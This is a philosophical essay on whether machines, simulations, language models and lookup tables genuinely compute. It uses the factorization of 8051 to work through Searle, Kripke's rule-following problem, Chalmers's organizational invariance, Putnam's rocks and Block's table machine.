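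In the factoring room, whether anyone has factored a number can depend on how the marks are read. If someone takes a squiggle as 0 and a squoggle as 1, the input card represents 140 and the output card represents 44 and 30, neither of which divides 140. On this reading nobody has factored anything, even though the marks, the rules and every movement of the pencil are the same as before.

Rescorla (2007) makes a related point about Turing machines, the idealised computers that work on strings of marks. "Strings of strokes are not numbers", and different textbooks link the strings to numbers in different ways. Until someone picks a notation, the question of which function of numbers a Turing machine computes has no answer.

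Searle also claimed that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it would match the program's structure. He thought a better definition could probably exclude walls, and David Chalmers and others have argued that it can. But Searle said that computation would still be observer-relative under such a definition.

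On this argument, a person who factors by rote really computes, but a machine does not. Searle held that a human clerk working through a long division is consciously following the rules, and that this explains why the clerk writes what he does. No outsider has to interpret the clerk as computing. The machine "is not literally following any rules at all", although its designers have made it behave exactly as if it were. The occupant of the factoring room is an awkward case in between, because that person consciously follows rules about squiggles, but someone outside has to make the squiggles stand for 8051.

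Searle added that the difference does not matter for practical and commercial purposes. The user of a shop-bought computer supplies the interpretation, and together the user and the machine can solve the problem. A tester who types 8051 and reads the reply in ordinary digits has settled the notation before the machine starts, so the tester can't make a wrong reply right by reinterpreting it.

### Does it matter who is looking?

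Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks that Searle was partly right about computation but that "observer-relative", which suggests that a machine might stop computing when nobody is watching, is the wrong term. On Preston's account, whether a machine computes depends on whether somebody at some time assigned its states to symbols, not on whether anyone is observing it or what they think of it. Preston compares this to money. A banknote in a locked drawer is still currency, because whether a piece of paper is currency depends on what a central bank once did, and given that history the question has an objective answer.

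Another critic, Ronald Endicott, had objected that some ways of treating a thing are simply correct, such as treating the people at an academic symposium as adults. Preston answers that engineers could call either voltage 0, as long as they are consistent, and that nothing in physics, chemistry or biology depends on such a decision for its properties.

On Preston's version, computers literally compute. The processors that spent ten days on RSA-896 were factoring it the whole time, even when nobody was watching, because engineers had already fixed what their voltages stood for. Unlike the heat they gave off, the factoring was not a fact of natural science. This seems the better form of the argument, because it keeps the point about 0 and 1 without making factoring depend on an observer being present. But it leaves little of the claim that machines only appear to calculate.

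### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner uses the argument against the idea that running a program could make a machine conscious. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper's findings do not represent the company's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

Lerchner separates two steps that occur when a voltage becomes a 1. First, the circuit settles into one of a few stable levels through physics alone. Then an agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, must decide that every voltage near a given level counts as the same symbol. He calls this second step alphabetization. In a chip that holds the number 8051, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts has real physical effects, but the number is still 8051 if both voltages count as 1.

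Lerchner argues that the mapmaker must be conscious. An agent must have concepts to assign symbols to them, and he thinks concepts are built out of experience. On his account, physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation, so trying to get consciousness out of computation reverses the order.

To show that a device's physics does not settle what it computes, Lerchner imagines one that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key the series is a melody, with another it is the same melody backwards, and with a third it is a stream of share prices. Factoring gives a sharper example, because how the marks are read also determines whether the answer is correct. Read from left to right, the marks on the two cards record a correct factorisation of 8051. Read from right to left, the marks produced by the same physical process give 6623 as the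 input and 101 and 67 as the outputs, which is wrong because the prime factors of 6623 are 37 and 179.

The last step of Lerchner's argument is the doubtful one. Even if nothing counts as a computation until a conscious being describes it as one, it doesn't follow that the machine's voltages can't amount to an experience, since they go through the same changes whether or not anyone describes them. Lerchner allows that a machine might be conscious because of its physical makeup, but says that its program could never be the reason. Lerchner has not refuted the view that the pattern of physical causes is what matters and that the program is just our name for that pattern.

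Lerchner's conclusion is about consciousness, so his argument doesn't affect whether the machine found the factors. He expects AI to become extremely capable while remaining a "non-sentient tool". The argument also doesn't apply to a person who factors by rote, since a living person has the required experience.

### Wittgenstein's accidental calculator

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked "Does a calculating machine calculate?" in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a collection of notes first published in 1956 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ludwig Wittgenstein*). He imagined that a calculating machine had come into existence by accident, and that when someone accidentally pressed its knobs, or an animal walked over it, it gave the product of 25 and 20.

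We can imagine the same for 8051. A landslide throws together a device with keys, a cat walks across them, and a strip of bark comes out with the marks "83 97". Wittgenstein suggested that mathematical signs must also have a use "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics. People count sheep and measure floors with numerals, and someone with 8051 square tiles can lay them in a rectangle of 83 by 97 with none left over. If nobody did such things, the marks on the bark would have no meaning.

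According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein held that we invent our systems of calculation and extend them by calculating and proving, and that the path of a proof does not exist before we construct it. On such a view, the rules of a human practice determine whether an answer is correct. A device outside every practice has no rules to follow or break, so Wittgenstein was not saying that the accidental device had missed some mathematical fact.

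The problem affects ordinary machines as well as cats and landslides, because what a machine does can't settle what it should do. In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, Raleigh traces this idea through several of Wittgenstein's examples, including the pianola, a piano that plays from a roll of punched paper. A hole in the roll can't simply mean whatever note it makes the pianola play, because a pianola in poor condition will hiss and bang. If the hole means the note that a pianola in good condition would play, we need to know what good condition is, and that depends on which notes the pianola is supposed to play. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein noted that we talk of a machine as if its future movements were already in it, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt.

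Suppose a factoring machine with a worn part answers "79 and 101" when given 8051. Everyone would call this an error. Yet the answer is as much a part of the machine's behaviour as its other answers, so a complete record of that behaviour would not show which answers were errors.

### A function that agrees with factoring on every test

Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He supposed that he had never added numbers as large as 57, and that he is now asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have said 5, given what he has always meant by "plus". The sceptic suggests that he used to mean "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum he has done fits quus as well as plus. Kripke looked for some fact about his past self that showed he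 had meant plus, and argued that his answers, mental images and dispositions all fail to show it.

Factoring has its own quus. Let T be the largest semiprime on which anyone has tested a system, and for any semiprime n define

$$Q(n)=\begin{cases}\text{the two prime factors of } n, & n\le T\\[2pt] 83 \text{ and } 97, & n>T\end{cases}$$

A system "quactors" if it computes Q. A thorough tester might try all 2,625 semiprimes below 10,000, including 8051, and find every answer correct. The system could still be either factoring or quactoring. The two differ at 10,001, whose factors are 73 and 137 and whose quactors are 83 and 97. If the tester also tries 10,001 and gets 73 and 137, that rules out this version of Q, and the sceptic proposes another that differs from factoring starting at the next semiprime, 10,003.

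Part of this is the familiar problem of generalising from a sample, which testers can reduce by trying enough fresh instances of a given size. But random testing gives no evidence about sizes nobody has sampled. A real machine also has a limit on the size of number it can take. If its memory holds only 300 digits and the sceptic sets the limit at 10³⁰⁰, factoring and quactoring agree on every answer the machine could give.

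The rest of Kripke's problem would remain even if we knew all the machine's future answers. If the machine outputs 73 and 137 for 10,001, the sceptic can maintain that it is a quactoring machine that has malfunctioned. If it outputs 83 and 97, its owner can maintain that it is a factoring machine that has malfunctioned. The outputs show only what the machine does, so we can't call one of them a malfunction without also knowing what the machine was supposed to do.

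A tester can reply that 73 × 137 is 10,001 and 83 × 97 is not, whatever the machine was supposed to do. The argument therefore does not change whether an answer is correct, and 83 × 97 is still a factorization of 8051. It does cast doubt on the claim that the system has a capacity to factor, because that claim covers numbers beyond the test and depends on distinguishing a failure to factor from success at a different task.

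Kripke's sceptical argument applies to people as much as to machines. His sceptic questioned a person, and could equally question a pupil who factors by rote, a professor of number theory or the tester's own multiplication. Kripke's solution, which he offered as a reading of Wittgenstein, was that we say a person means plus when the person's answers agree with ours often enough for us to trust them. No fact about the person in isolation makes it so. Someone could refuse to apply this standard to machines, but the argument gives no reason to. People already rely on calculators, check them against one another and return the faulty ones.

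### The reply from dispositions

The main published reply is that Kripke gave up on dispositions too soon, because a person or machine would answer far more questions than it has actually answered. Simon Blackburn defended a version of this in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984). Kripke had objected that our dispositions are finite, since nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Blackburn replied that a glass is finite too, yet its brittleness covers endlessly many blows that it will never receive. Kripke had also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, so we cannot tell from their dispositions which answers are correct. Blackburn responded by including how people would correct themselves if they checked their work.

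This handles the machine that output "79 and 101" fairly well. Suppose it is built to multiply its factors before stopping, and on a second run it gets 7979, rejects the pair and continues until it reaches 83 and 97. The first answer then counts as a slip because the machine's own further operation corrects it.

An account based on the machine's dispositions does less well when the fault is in the design. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely, who was computing with pairs of primes, found that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions wrong. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 should begin 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374, because some entries were missing from a table it used for division. The chip was disposed to return that figure every time, so repeating the division would never have corrected it. People called it an error because Intel had meant the chip to divide.

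Kripke argued that what counts as a malfunction in a machine depends on the program its designer intended. That is enough for an engineer, but a sceptic will ask what made it true that the designers of Intel's faulty chip intended division and not some function that agrees with the chip's output. Philosophers still disagree about whether any account of dispositions can answer this without assuming the standard of correctness it was meant to explain.

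### The seven systems again

A factoring program's outputs differ greatly from those of a stored table or a network that is right one time in ten, but Searle's Chinese room argument applies equally to all three, and to the tipped-off system. Searle argued that a person could follow whatever formal principles a programmer puts in without understanding. He stressed that this was different from saying that machines can reach the same output by different principles.

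On this view, an emulated clerk also only appears to calculate, even if the emulation copies every nerve cell. Searle considered a program that simulates the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, then imagined a man reproducing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the program copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts. Similarly, the emulated clerk doesn't know what 83 is, as the living clerk does, even though both reach it as the 23rd prime they try.

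A relay depends on who is at the other end. If it passes 8051 to a mathematician, the mathematician, not the relay, understands the answer.

The sceptic's argument doesn't distinguish between the systems either, although it applies more easily to the table. The table's 325 lines stop at 97 × 97, or 9409, and they fit factoring no better than they fit any function that gives the same answers up to that point and different ones after it. The program contains instructions for larger numbers, though the sceptic can still ask what makes us read them as we do.

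The novelist who has a character announce "71 and 113" is only pretending to factor, despite knowing what the numerals mean and having all the intentionality that Searle requires. The novelist's factors are wrong, and a trial-division program that understands nothing would have found the right ones.

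## The view that simulating a computation is carrying it out

A trial-division program can find the factors 83 and 97 while running on an emulated computer, which exists only as numbers in another computer's memory. Museums and hobbyists use emulated computers to run software written for machines that no longer work. The factors found this way are real factors, but the rain in Searle's simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. People who hold that simulating a computation is carrying it out explain the difference by saying that simulation preserves only some properties, and that factoring is one of them.

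### A computer inside a computer

Suppose a laptop emulates a 1970s computer that can subtract but has no instruction for dividing. The old computer's program tests whether a prime divides 8051 by subtracting the prime repeatedly until the number left is smaller than the prime. The laptop's memory holds the number left, the prime, the count of subtractions and the program. To simulate each step, the laptop reads the program's next instruction, works out what the old computer would have done, and updates its memory to match.

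With the prime 2, the emulated computer makes 4,025 subtractions and has 1 left over. With 3, it makes 2,683 and has 2 left over. After the 22nd prime, 79, it has made 14,233 subtractions in total without finding a factor. With 83, the first subtraction leaves 7,968 and the 97th leaves nothing. The computer then stops and prints the prime, 83, and the count, 97.

The laptop had to subtract 83 from 8051 to change the number in its memory to 7968, so the subtraction really took place. The emulation is slow because the laptop may need dozens of steps for each step of the old computer, but the 83 it produces at the end does divide 8051, and it would make no sense to call it a simulated factor.

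A film might show the same old computer with its lights flashing, printing "71 and 113" as the factors of 8051. No one has to do any arithmetic to film the scene, and the two numbers don't multiply to 8051. If the scriptwriter had looked up the correct factors, 83 and 97, the prop would still print them after an actor typed in 8633, whereas the emulated computer would print 89 and 97. The same difference exists in the building game Minecraft, where a player can paint a calculator on a wall or use the game's simulated switches to build one that adds numbers.

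### What has to stay the same

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012, written in 1993) explains which properties survive simulation by what they depend on. He calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. This pattern leaves out what the parts are made of and what kind of link connects them. A property is an "organizational invariant" if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the causal topology, such as moving the system, stretching it, swapping a small part for another that does the same job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

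A computer model can copy the pattern because its own parts affect one another. Chalmers concludes that a model replicates a property, rather than merely simulating it, if the property is an organizational invariant. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, quote a version of this criterion from another of his works, on which a simulation of X can be an X when being an X depends only on the system's functional organization. Functional organization here means the causal topology in enough detail to determine how the system behaves.

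A storm fails the criterion because it has to involve wind and air. Digestion fails it too. If someone replaced the parts of a stomach with metal, one at a time, and kept the causal pattern intact, at some point it would stop breaking down food. Chalmers accepts that a stomach, like every physical system, carries out some computation. But a desktop computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion.

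Two chess players can replace the pieces with bottle tops, or the board with cells in a computer's memory, and they are still playing chess as long as every move is legal. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations* observes that most people accept that a simulated chess game is a chess game and that simulated addition is addition. It also points out that a Hollywood storm, simulated with sprinklers and wind machines, does leave the actors wet. Which features of the original a simulation preserves depends on how it is made as well as on what it simulates.

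Trial division also passes this test. The clerk can use slate instead of paper, or a chip can do the subtractions, and the work can go a thousand times more slowly. The procedure will still stop at 83 if the remainder determines whether the clerk stops or tries the next prime. Finding a factor doesn't even require this organization, because Fermat's method is organized quite differently and finds the same pair.

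Chalmers defines a computation by its states and the causal links between them, without reference to what the states mean. His criterion therefore guarantees that an emulation goes through the same pattern of states as the original, but not that those states stand for 8051 and 83. In the factoring room, a reader who swapped 0 and 1 took the same marks for 140 and 44. Calling the process factoring requires both the causal pattern and a convention for reading it. This is equally true of the original computer, and whoever builds the emulator keeps the original convention.

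Some properties depend on history. The textbook chapter contrasts artificial urea, which chemists accept as urea because it has the right properties, with an artificial Château Latour. Dennett argued that even a chemically perfect copy of the wine wouldn't be Château Latour, because it wasn't made in the right place and in the right way. A number is a factor of 8051 however it was found, just as urea is urea however it was made. Having been found by the clerk is more like being Château Latour, so an emulation's answer can't have that property, however accurate the emulation is.

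### "Fake calculations"

An earlier version of the view appears in Hofstadter (1981), *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a conversation among three students. Pat, a biology student, insists that a simulation is never the real thing. Sandy, a philosophy student, asks whether computers then do "fake calculations". Pat replies that the calculations can't be exactly fake, since the answers are right, but that they are still just patterns with no understanding behind them.

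Sandy answers that if calculating has to feel the way it feels to a schoolchild, a program that really calculates will be very complicated. It will get careless, scrawl its answers illegibly and sometimes doodle on its paper. Sandy thinks somebody could eventually write such a program, and it would teach us something about schoolchildren. But it would be no more reliable than a shop assistant adding up a bill by hand, and it seems odd to say that this program calculates and a cash register doesn't.

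Sandy then adapts a passage from Dennett's book *Brainstorms*. If cash registers can't really calculate because they only spin their gears, then they can't really spin their gears either, because they only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people can't really calculate because they only manipulate mental symbols, and they can't really manipulate symbols because their neurons only fire. If a lower-level description always ruled out the higher-level one, nothing would ever have calculated anything.

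This is a good answer to anyone who says that a computer "only" shuffles symbols. It is less effective against Searle's later argument that zeros and ones, unlike gears and neurons, depend on someone interpreting them. Searle was not claiming that lower levels are more real in general.

Sandy also tries to defend the claim that a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. A detailed enough simulation could include people who get drenched, and an outsider would need only "computational glasses" to see the flood in the computer's memory. Pat and the third student, Chris, are not persuaded, and Sandy admits at one point that calling it a hurricane is "pretty silly". One can defend simulated calculation without this claim, because the emulated computer's 83 leaves the simulation as an ordinary number that people can use without special glasses.

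### A coin toss in a language model

Whoever writes an emulator matches it to the original computer instruction by instruction. Nobody does this for a language model that plays a mathematician, so it is much less clear which steps the model has carried out. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, offers a definition that can help. It describes both the model and the thing it simulates as causal models, meaning lists of variables with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Simmons's hypothesis is that a language model simulates something for an observer if the observer's picture of that thing is a causal abstraction of the model, which is roughly a correct but coarser description of how the model behaves. In symbols, the condition is

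$$M_O(\mathrm{Pr}_O)=\tau_O\big(M_L(\mathrm{Pr}_L)\big)$$

The left side is the distribution of outcomes the observer O expects from the real thing. On the right, M_L(Pr_L) is the distribution of texts the language model produces in response to O's prompts, and τ_O is O's rule for translating those texts into outcomes. The simulation succeeds if the two sides are equal, and succeeds approximately if they are close.

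Simmons considers a fair coin. The observer expects heads half the time, uses one of three prompts ("flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin") and counts the words "Heads" and "Tails" as the two outcomes. A model succeeds if it gives each word a probability of one half. One that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 comes close if the software picks words at random according to their probabilities. In Simmons's test, this left a gap of about 0.01 between the observer's expectation and the model's output, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. If the software always picks the likelier word, the same model answers "Heads" every time and the gap is 0.5.

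In another of Simmons's examples, the model produces "H" and "T" with equal probability and fails only because the observer's key doesn't include those letters. For an observer who adds them to the key, the model succeeds. Simmons accepts that a system can therefore simulate something for one person and not for another.

The coin example tests only outputs, which isn't enough for factoring. Suppose a tester asks for the factors of 8051 half the time and of 8633 the other half, and so expects "83 and 97" and "89 and 97" equally often. A model that swaps the two answers gives each one half the time but is always wrong. This doesn't matter for a coin, because no particular toss has a right answer, but in factoring the model's answer has to match the expected one for each number.

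Even then, the tester has established only output matching. To say that the model carried out the mathematician's steps, we have to include those steps in the observer's picture, with variables for the prime under test, the remainder and the decision to stop or go on. The model's text must then translate into the right values of these variables for many different numbers. The steps must also depend on one another as they do for the mathematician. To check this, we need interventions, such as placing a coin heads up by hand, which Simmons's definitions allow but the example leaves out.

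For example, a tester could interrupt the model's story after the mathematician has divided 8051 by 7, and change the remainder in the text from 1 to 0. A mathematician who trusted that line would stop and announce 7 and 1150. If the model does the same, its written divisions are producing its answer. If it carries on to "83 and 97" regardless, then its answer may have come from somewhere else, and the divisions may be decoration. (A careful mathematician would notice the mistake and go back, so the tester has to decide beforehand which sort of mathematician the model is supposed to be playing.)

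On this account, a language model that simulates a mathematician has carried out the mathematician's steps if they correspond to steps the model takes, and if changing one of the model's steps changes what follows as it would for the mathematician. A story in which the mathematician glances at 8051 and announces the factors contains no steps to compare. Any steps the model took to find the factors were inside the network, and the story can't show what they were.

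### Who factored it, the model or the character?

If the story passes this test, one can still ask whether the model or the mathematician in the story factored 8051. *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by the pseudonymous janus, distinguishes the two. It describes the model as a simulator and the characters in its text as "simulacra", or likenesses. It compares the model's rule for choosing the next piece of text to the laws of physics. Characters appear, act and disappear under that rule, as people do under physics.

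When a clerk factors a number, nobody credits the laws of physics, so the comparison suggests that the mathematician in the story did the factoring. But the comparison is about the text and doesn't imply that the network contains a working copy of a mathematician's mind. The network may produce the mathematician's lines in a way that no mathematician would.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, describes the same behaviour as role play. This suggests the opposite answer, because an actor who really does a sum on stage has done it, whichever character they are playing. Shanahan and two colleagues illustrated the idea with twenty questions. A model playing the game outputs a statement that it has thought of an object, but it need not have settled on one. Regenerating its last reply may produce a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

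Factoring doesn't allow this kind of improvisation. Suppose a tester types in a new 270-digit semiprime and the character says that it has the two factors in mind. Only one pair is correct, so the character can't reveal it unless something computes it. A character can be worse at factoring than the model that plays it, like Turing's machine with its deliberate mistakes, but it can't be better than the model and whatever tools the model has.

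Perhaps the simulator and the system it simulates both carry out the computation. Chalmers discusses a demon that runs a simulation of a brain by hand, and argues that the demon and the brain are two separate systems, even if the demon has memorised everything and runs the whole simulation in its head. He also accepts that any system carrying out a complex computation is carrying out many simpler ones. In the same way, the laptop and the old computer it simulates both factored 8051, and the model and the mathematician it simulates might both have done so too.

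For someone testing an AI system, it is usually more useful to attribute the ability to the model than to the mathematician it simulates. The mathematician lasts only as long as the text, and the model may later show the same ability while simulating another character. A series of right answers to new questions is therefore good evidence that the model has the ability, but a wrong answer from one character does little to show that the model lacks it.

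### Rocks and waterfalls

If a computation is only a pattern, someone may be able to find that pattern anywhere. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object carries out every simple computation. For example, someone could record a rock's exact physical state at 23 moments over ten minutes. The states would all differ slightly, so each could have its own label. The first could be labeled "2 leaves 1", meaning that dividing 8051 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, the next "3 leaves 2", and so on through the primes to "83 leaves 0". Under these labels, the rock has divided 8051 by 23 primes and found a factor.

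Chalmers replies that the labels fit only what actually happened. In a computer running trial division, a remainder of 0 makes the program stop, so it would have stopped at 3 if the number had been 8049. The rock would have warmed in the sun in the same way whatever number anyone had in mind. Chalmers therefore requires counterfactual structure, meaning facts about what the system would have done if things had been different. Every step the computation allows must correspond to a reliable causal link in the object, including steps that don't occur on a particular run.

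Chalmers concedes that Putnam's argument can be repaired for computations that take no input and whose states have no parts. So he also requires the states to have parts, which must correspond to separate parts of the object. This makes the standard very hard to meet by accident. For example, a small trial-division machine might store a four-digit number, a two-digit prime and a two-digit remainder. Those eight digits have 10⁸ possible combinations, and each must lead to the right one of 10⁸ possible successors. By Chalmers's method of estimating, the chance that an arbitrary object meets all these conditions is one in a number written as 1 followed by 800 million zeros.

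The same requirement excludes recordings. A film of a clerk factoring 8051 shows every step in the right order, but changing one frame does not change the next. The clerk carried out a trial division during filming, and playing the film does not carry it out again.

A waterfall is harder to exclude, because it does respond to different starting points. We could pick 2,625 states of the water at the top of Niagara Falls and label each with one of the semiprimes below 10,000, then find the state that each one leads to at the bottom and label it with the factors. The state labelled 8051 leads to the state labelled "83 and 97". If the water had started in the state labelled 8049, it would have ended in the one labelled "3 and 2683". The waterfall can't be doing trial division, because nothing in it corresponds to the separate steps, but its inputs and outputs match factoring perfectly, including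 for the starting states that didn't occur.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies to this case by asking how anyone would use a waterfall to choose chess moves. We would need a procedure for turning a chess position into a state of the water, and another for reading a good move off the result. These two procedures would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it, with similar time and memory.

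In the factoring version, whoever wrote the labels at the bottom had already factored 8051, so we could turn off the waterfall and still read "83 and 97" from the list of labels. On the laptop, by contrast, the translation only converts ordinary digits to binary and back, which is quick even for a 270-digit number and doesn't help find the factors. The laptop would not output 83 without the emulated subtractions.

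Aaronson concludes from this that, in general, calling two computations equivalent means something only if we can translate between them by methods too weak to solve the problem on their own. Notation has to meet the same standard. If testers wrote every whole number as a product of primes, they would type 8051 as "83 × 97", and a machine that copied its input would get full marks.

The rule is more decisive for large numbers than for small ones, since 23 divisions are not much more work than some translations. It also assumes that factoring is harder than converting between notations, which is widely believed but unproven. Still, it largely answers Searle's worry about who assigns the zeros and ones. People do have to choose how to read an ordinary computer's states, but the computer does almost all of the computation.

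### What each of the seven systems carries out

A program running the number field sieve carries it out, and an emulated clerk carries out trial division. The tipped-off system does divide by 83, but by nothing else. A system that looks up answers in a stored table is searching a list, so it doesn't simulate trial division in Chalmers's sense, even where its answers are identical. A relay passes messages, and any factoring happens at the other end. If an emulated computer does the factoring there, the emulation is no reason to discount it.

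A network trained on semiprimes carries out some computation too, but training it on correct factors doesn't determine which one, because many procedures give the same answers on the training examples. The novelist's mathematician carries out no computation, because no step in the novel takes 8051 to "71 and 113". Readers would have no reason to expect a different answer if the novelist had started from 8633.

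### Understanding and experience

Someone can accept this view about factoring without extending it to understanding. A reader persuaded by Searle's Chinese room can say that doing a trial division is just carrying out its steps, but that understanding the number 83 involves more than carrying out steps.

Factoring also has a test that understanding lacks. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that today's language models duplicate understanding rather than just simulate it, but admits that we have no independent criterion for telling a system that understands from one that behaves as if it did. We can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, so the argument that a system really factors doesn't have to rest on a theory of what factoring is.

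Chalmers thinks it is a mistake to limit this view to factoring. He argues that states such as belief and learning are defined by how they interact with other states and with behaviour. If so, they are organizational invariants, and a faithful enough simulation of a mathematician has them. He makes an exception for anything that depends on the surroundings. Knowing that it is raining, for instance, requires that it be raining, which a system's internal organization cannot ensure. Nunes and Antunes add that the line between simulating and duplicating is often unclear for bodily functions as well. It would be strange, for example, to say that people with artificial legs only simulate walking.

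Dennett defends the extension with a version of the systems reply. In an answer to Searle in The New York Review of Books, he takes up Searle's comparison with digesting a pizza. A stomach might digest a pizza, but it is hopeless to look for the part of a person that enjoys it, although the person certainly does. The same may be true of understanding. This removes an objection, but it gives no reason to think that the room understands. For that, Dennett needs something like the view that the mind is an "abstract sort of thing" that doesn't depend on any particular body. Searle quoted this view from a book by Dennett and Hofstadter in a review for the same publication.

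Experience is the hardest case, because feeling a pain doesn't seem to be a matter of what the pain does. Chalmers has an argument for it all the same, which he calls "dancing qualia". (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) It starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove:

1. Suppose that a brain and a silicon copy with the same causal topology have different experiences.
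2. Replace the brain's neurons with chips one at a time. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences, say red in one and blue in the other.
3. Take the first of these systems and install the other's chips beside the neurons that they would replace, with a switch between them.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. The experience changes from red to blue and back again, but the causal pattern stays the same, so the system never notices and never says anything about it.

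Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the original assumption was false. Hofstadter's Sandy takes a similar position, that consciousness comes from the right pattern of organization. Sandy is quite sure that chess programs don't have that pattern, so even on this view a program could calculate without being conscious.

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, rejects the extension by comparing thinking to heating. A computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace, but the simulation can't heat a real house. That failure is obvious, whereas only the thinker can observe thinking directly, and Harnad believes this is why people can imagine that computation is enough. Someone who agrees with Harnad can respond to the switch by saying that experiences may change without anyone noticing. This response is uncomfortable but not contradictory, and the argument works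 only if it is contradictory.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue from biology that only a living body that maintains itself can have experiences, and that AI is "at best a functional mimic". If they are right, experience is more like digestion, which a simulation doesn't carry out, than chess, which it does. But their argument relies on the theory that consciousness is a fundamental part of reality, and they accept that observation alone can't decide between that theory and its rivals. Lerchner reached a similar conclusion from the claim that symbols need a conscious mapmaker. None of these arguments gives a reason to doubt the emulated computer's answer of 83, because computing it doesn't require experience.

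The reply to Putnam's rock may itself be a reason to accept this view for factoring but not for experience. If one machine factors 8051, and an engineer removes from a second, identical machine every part that this run doesn't use, the two go through exactly the same states on the way to 83. By Chalmers's standard, only the complete machine carries out the computation, because the other would fail on 8049. That is the right result for a capacity, which has to cover more than one number, but it is much stranger for an experience. As the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989, it is hard to see how removing parts that were doing nothing could change what a machine is feeling now.

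## The view that the method decides whether a capacity is genuine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject without, he argued, having any intelligence. Programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. After the person's next sentence, the machine finds a conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and prints the next line.

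Block argued against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The machine he imagined has that capacity, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it in. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

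Block thought a nonhuman process could also produce intelligence. He imagined Martians who behave just as we do, but whose minds psychologists find to work on quite different principles. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. Psychologism only has to rule out at least one kind of process, and his example is looking up recorded replies. He also thought that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine rather than its programmers.

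### A table of every 2048-bit key

The factoring version of Block's machine is a stored table that covers every semiprime of a given size. A typical 2048-bit RSA key is the product of two 1024-bit primes. About one in 710 of the whole numbers with 1024 bits is prime, so the number of different pairs is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2^{1023}}{710}\right)^2\approx 2^{2026}$$

or 8 × 10⁶⁰⁹. Each line of the table needs 2048 bits for the key and 1024 for one prime, since a division gives the other. The whole table would take up more than 10⁶¹³ bits. Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits.

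A table for shorter keys would also be too large to store. McPherrin factored a 512-bit key on a desktop computer, but a table of every such key would need about 4 × 10¹⁵¹ bits.

Looking up a key in the table would be very fast, if we ignore the time needed to travel around it. With the lines in numerical order, a search that halves the remaining lines at each step would find any key in about 2,026 steps. Anyone who excludes the table as inefficient must therefore be objecting to its size, not the number of steps.

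Compiling the table would take only multiplication, whereas somebody had to think of every pun in Block's conversations.

### What the size of the table does and doesn't protect

Block expected people to object that his machine was impossibly large. Using an estimate by the psychologist George Miller of the number of 20-word sentences, he put the number of hour-long conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He answered that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible". His opponents were defining intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without having a better one.

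Aaronson describes a reply that several critics have made to Searle's Chinese room, and it applies to Block's machine too. The critics accept that a giant table would understand nothing, but call it a philosophical fiction. They argue that if a program small enough to exist passed Turing's test, we would have to suppose that it contained representations of concepts and abilities to learn and reason in order to explain how it passed. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting, but is reluctant to say that a program's size could settle whether it is conscious.

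In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber extended the reply by arguing that passing a Turing test can be a statistical proof of intelligence, though not a logical one, because physics limits how much any machine can store. In a later paper he concluded that memorising machines could pass only tests too short to count as Turing tests.

The same reasoning works well for factoring. A table that used all 10¹²² bits would hold about 3 × 10¹¹⁸ keys, so a fresh 2048-bit key would have roughly a one in 10⁴⁹¹ chance of being in it. A single correct answer would therefore rule out a stored table for all practical purposes, as long as the tester chose the primes at random and kept them secret. This reasoning doesn't work for small numbers, because a table of only 325 lines covers every product of two primes that are each below 100.

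Block's argument and the reply from size are compatible. A table could in principle give the right factors every time without working them out. But because the table would have to be so large, we can still infer from correct answers for large new numbers that something worked the factors out.

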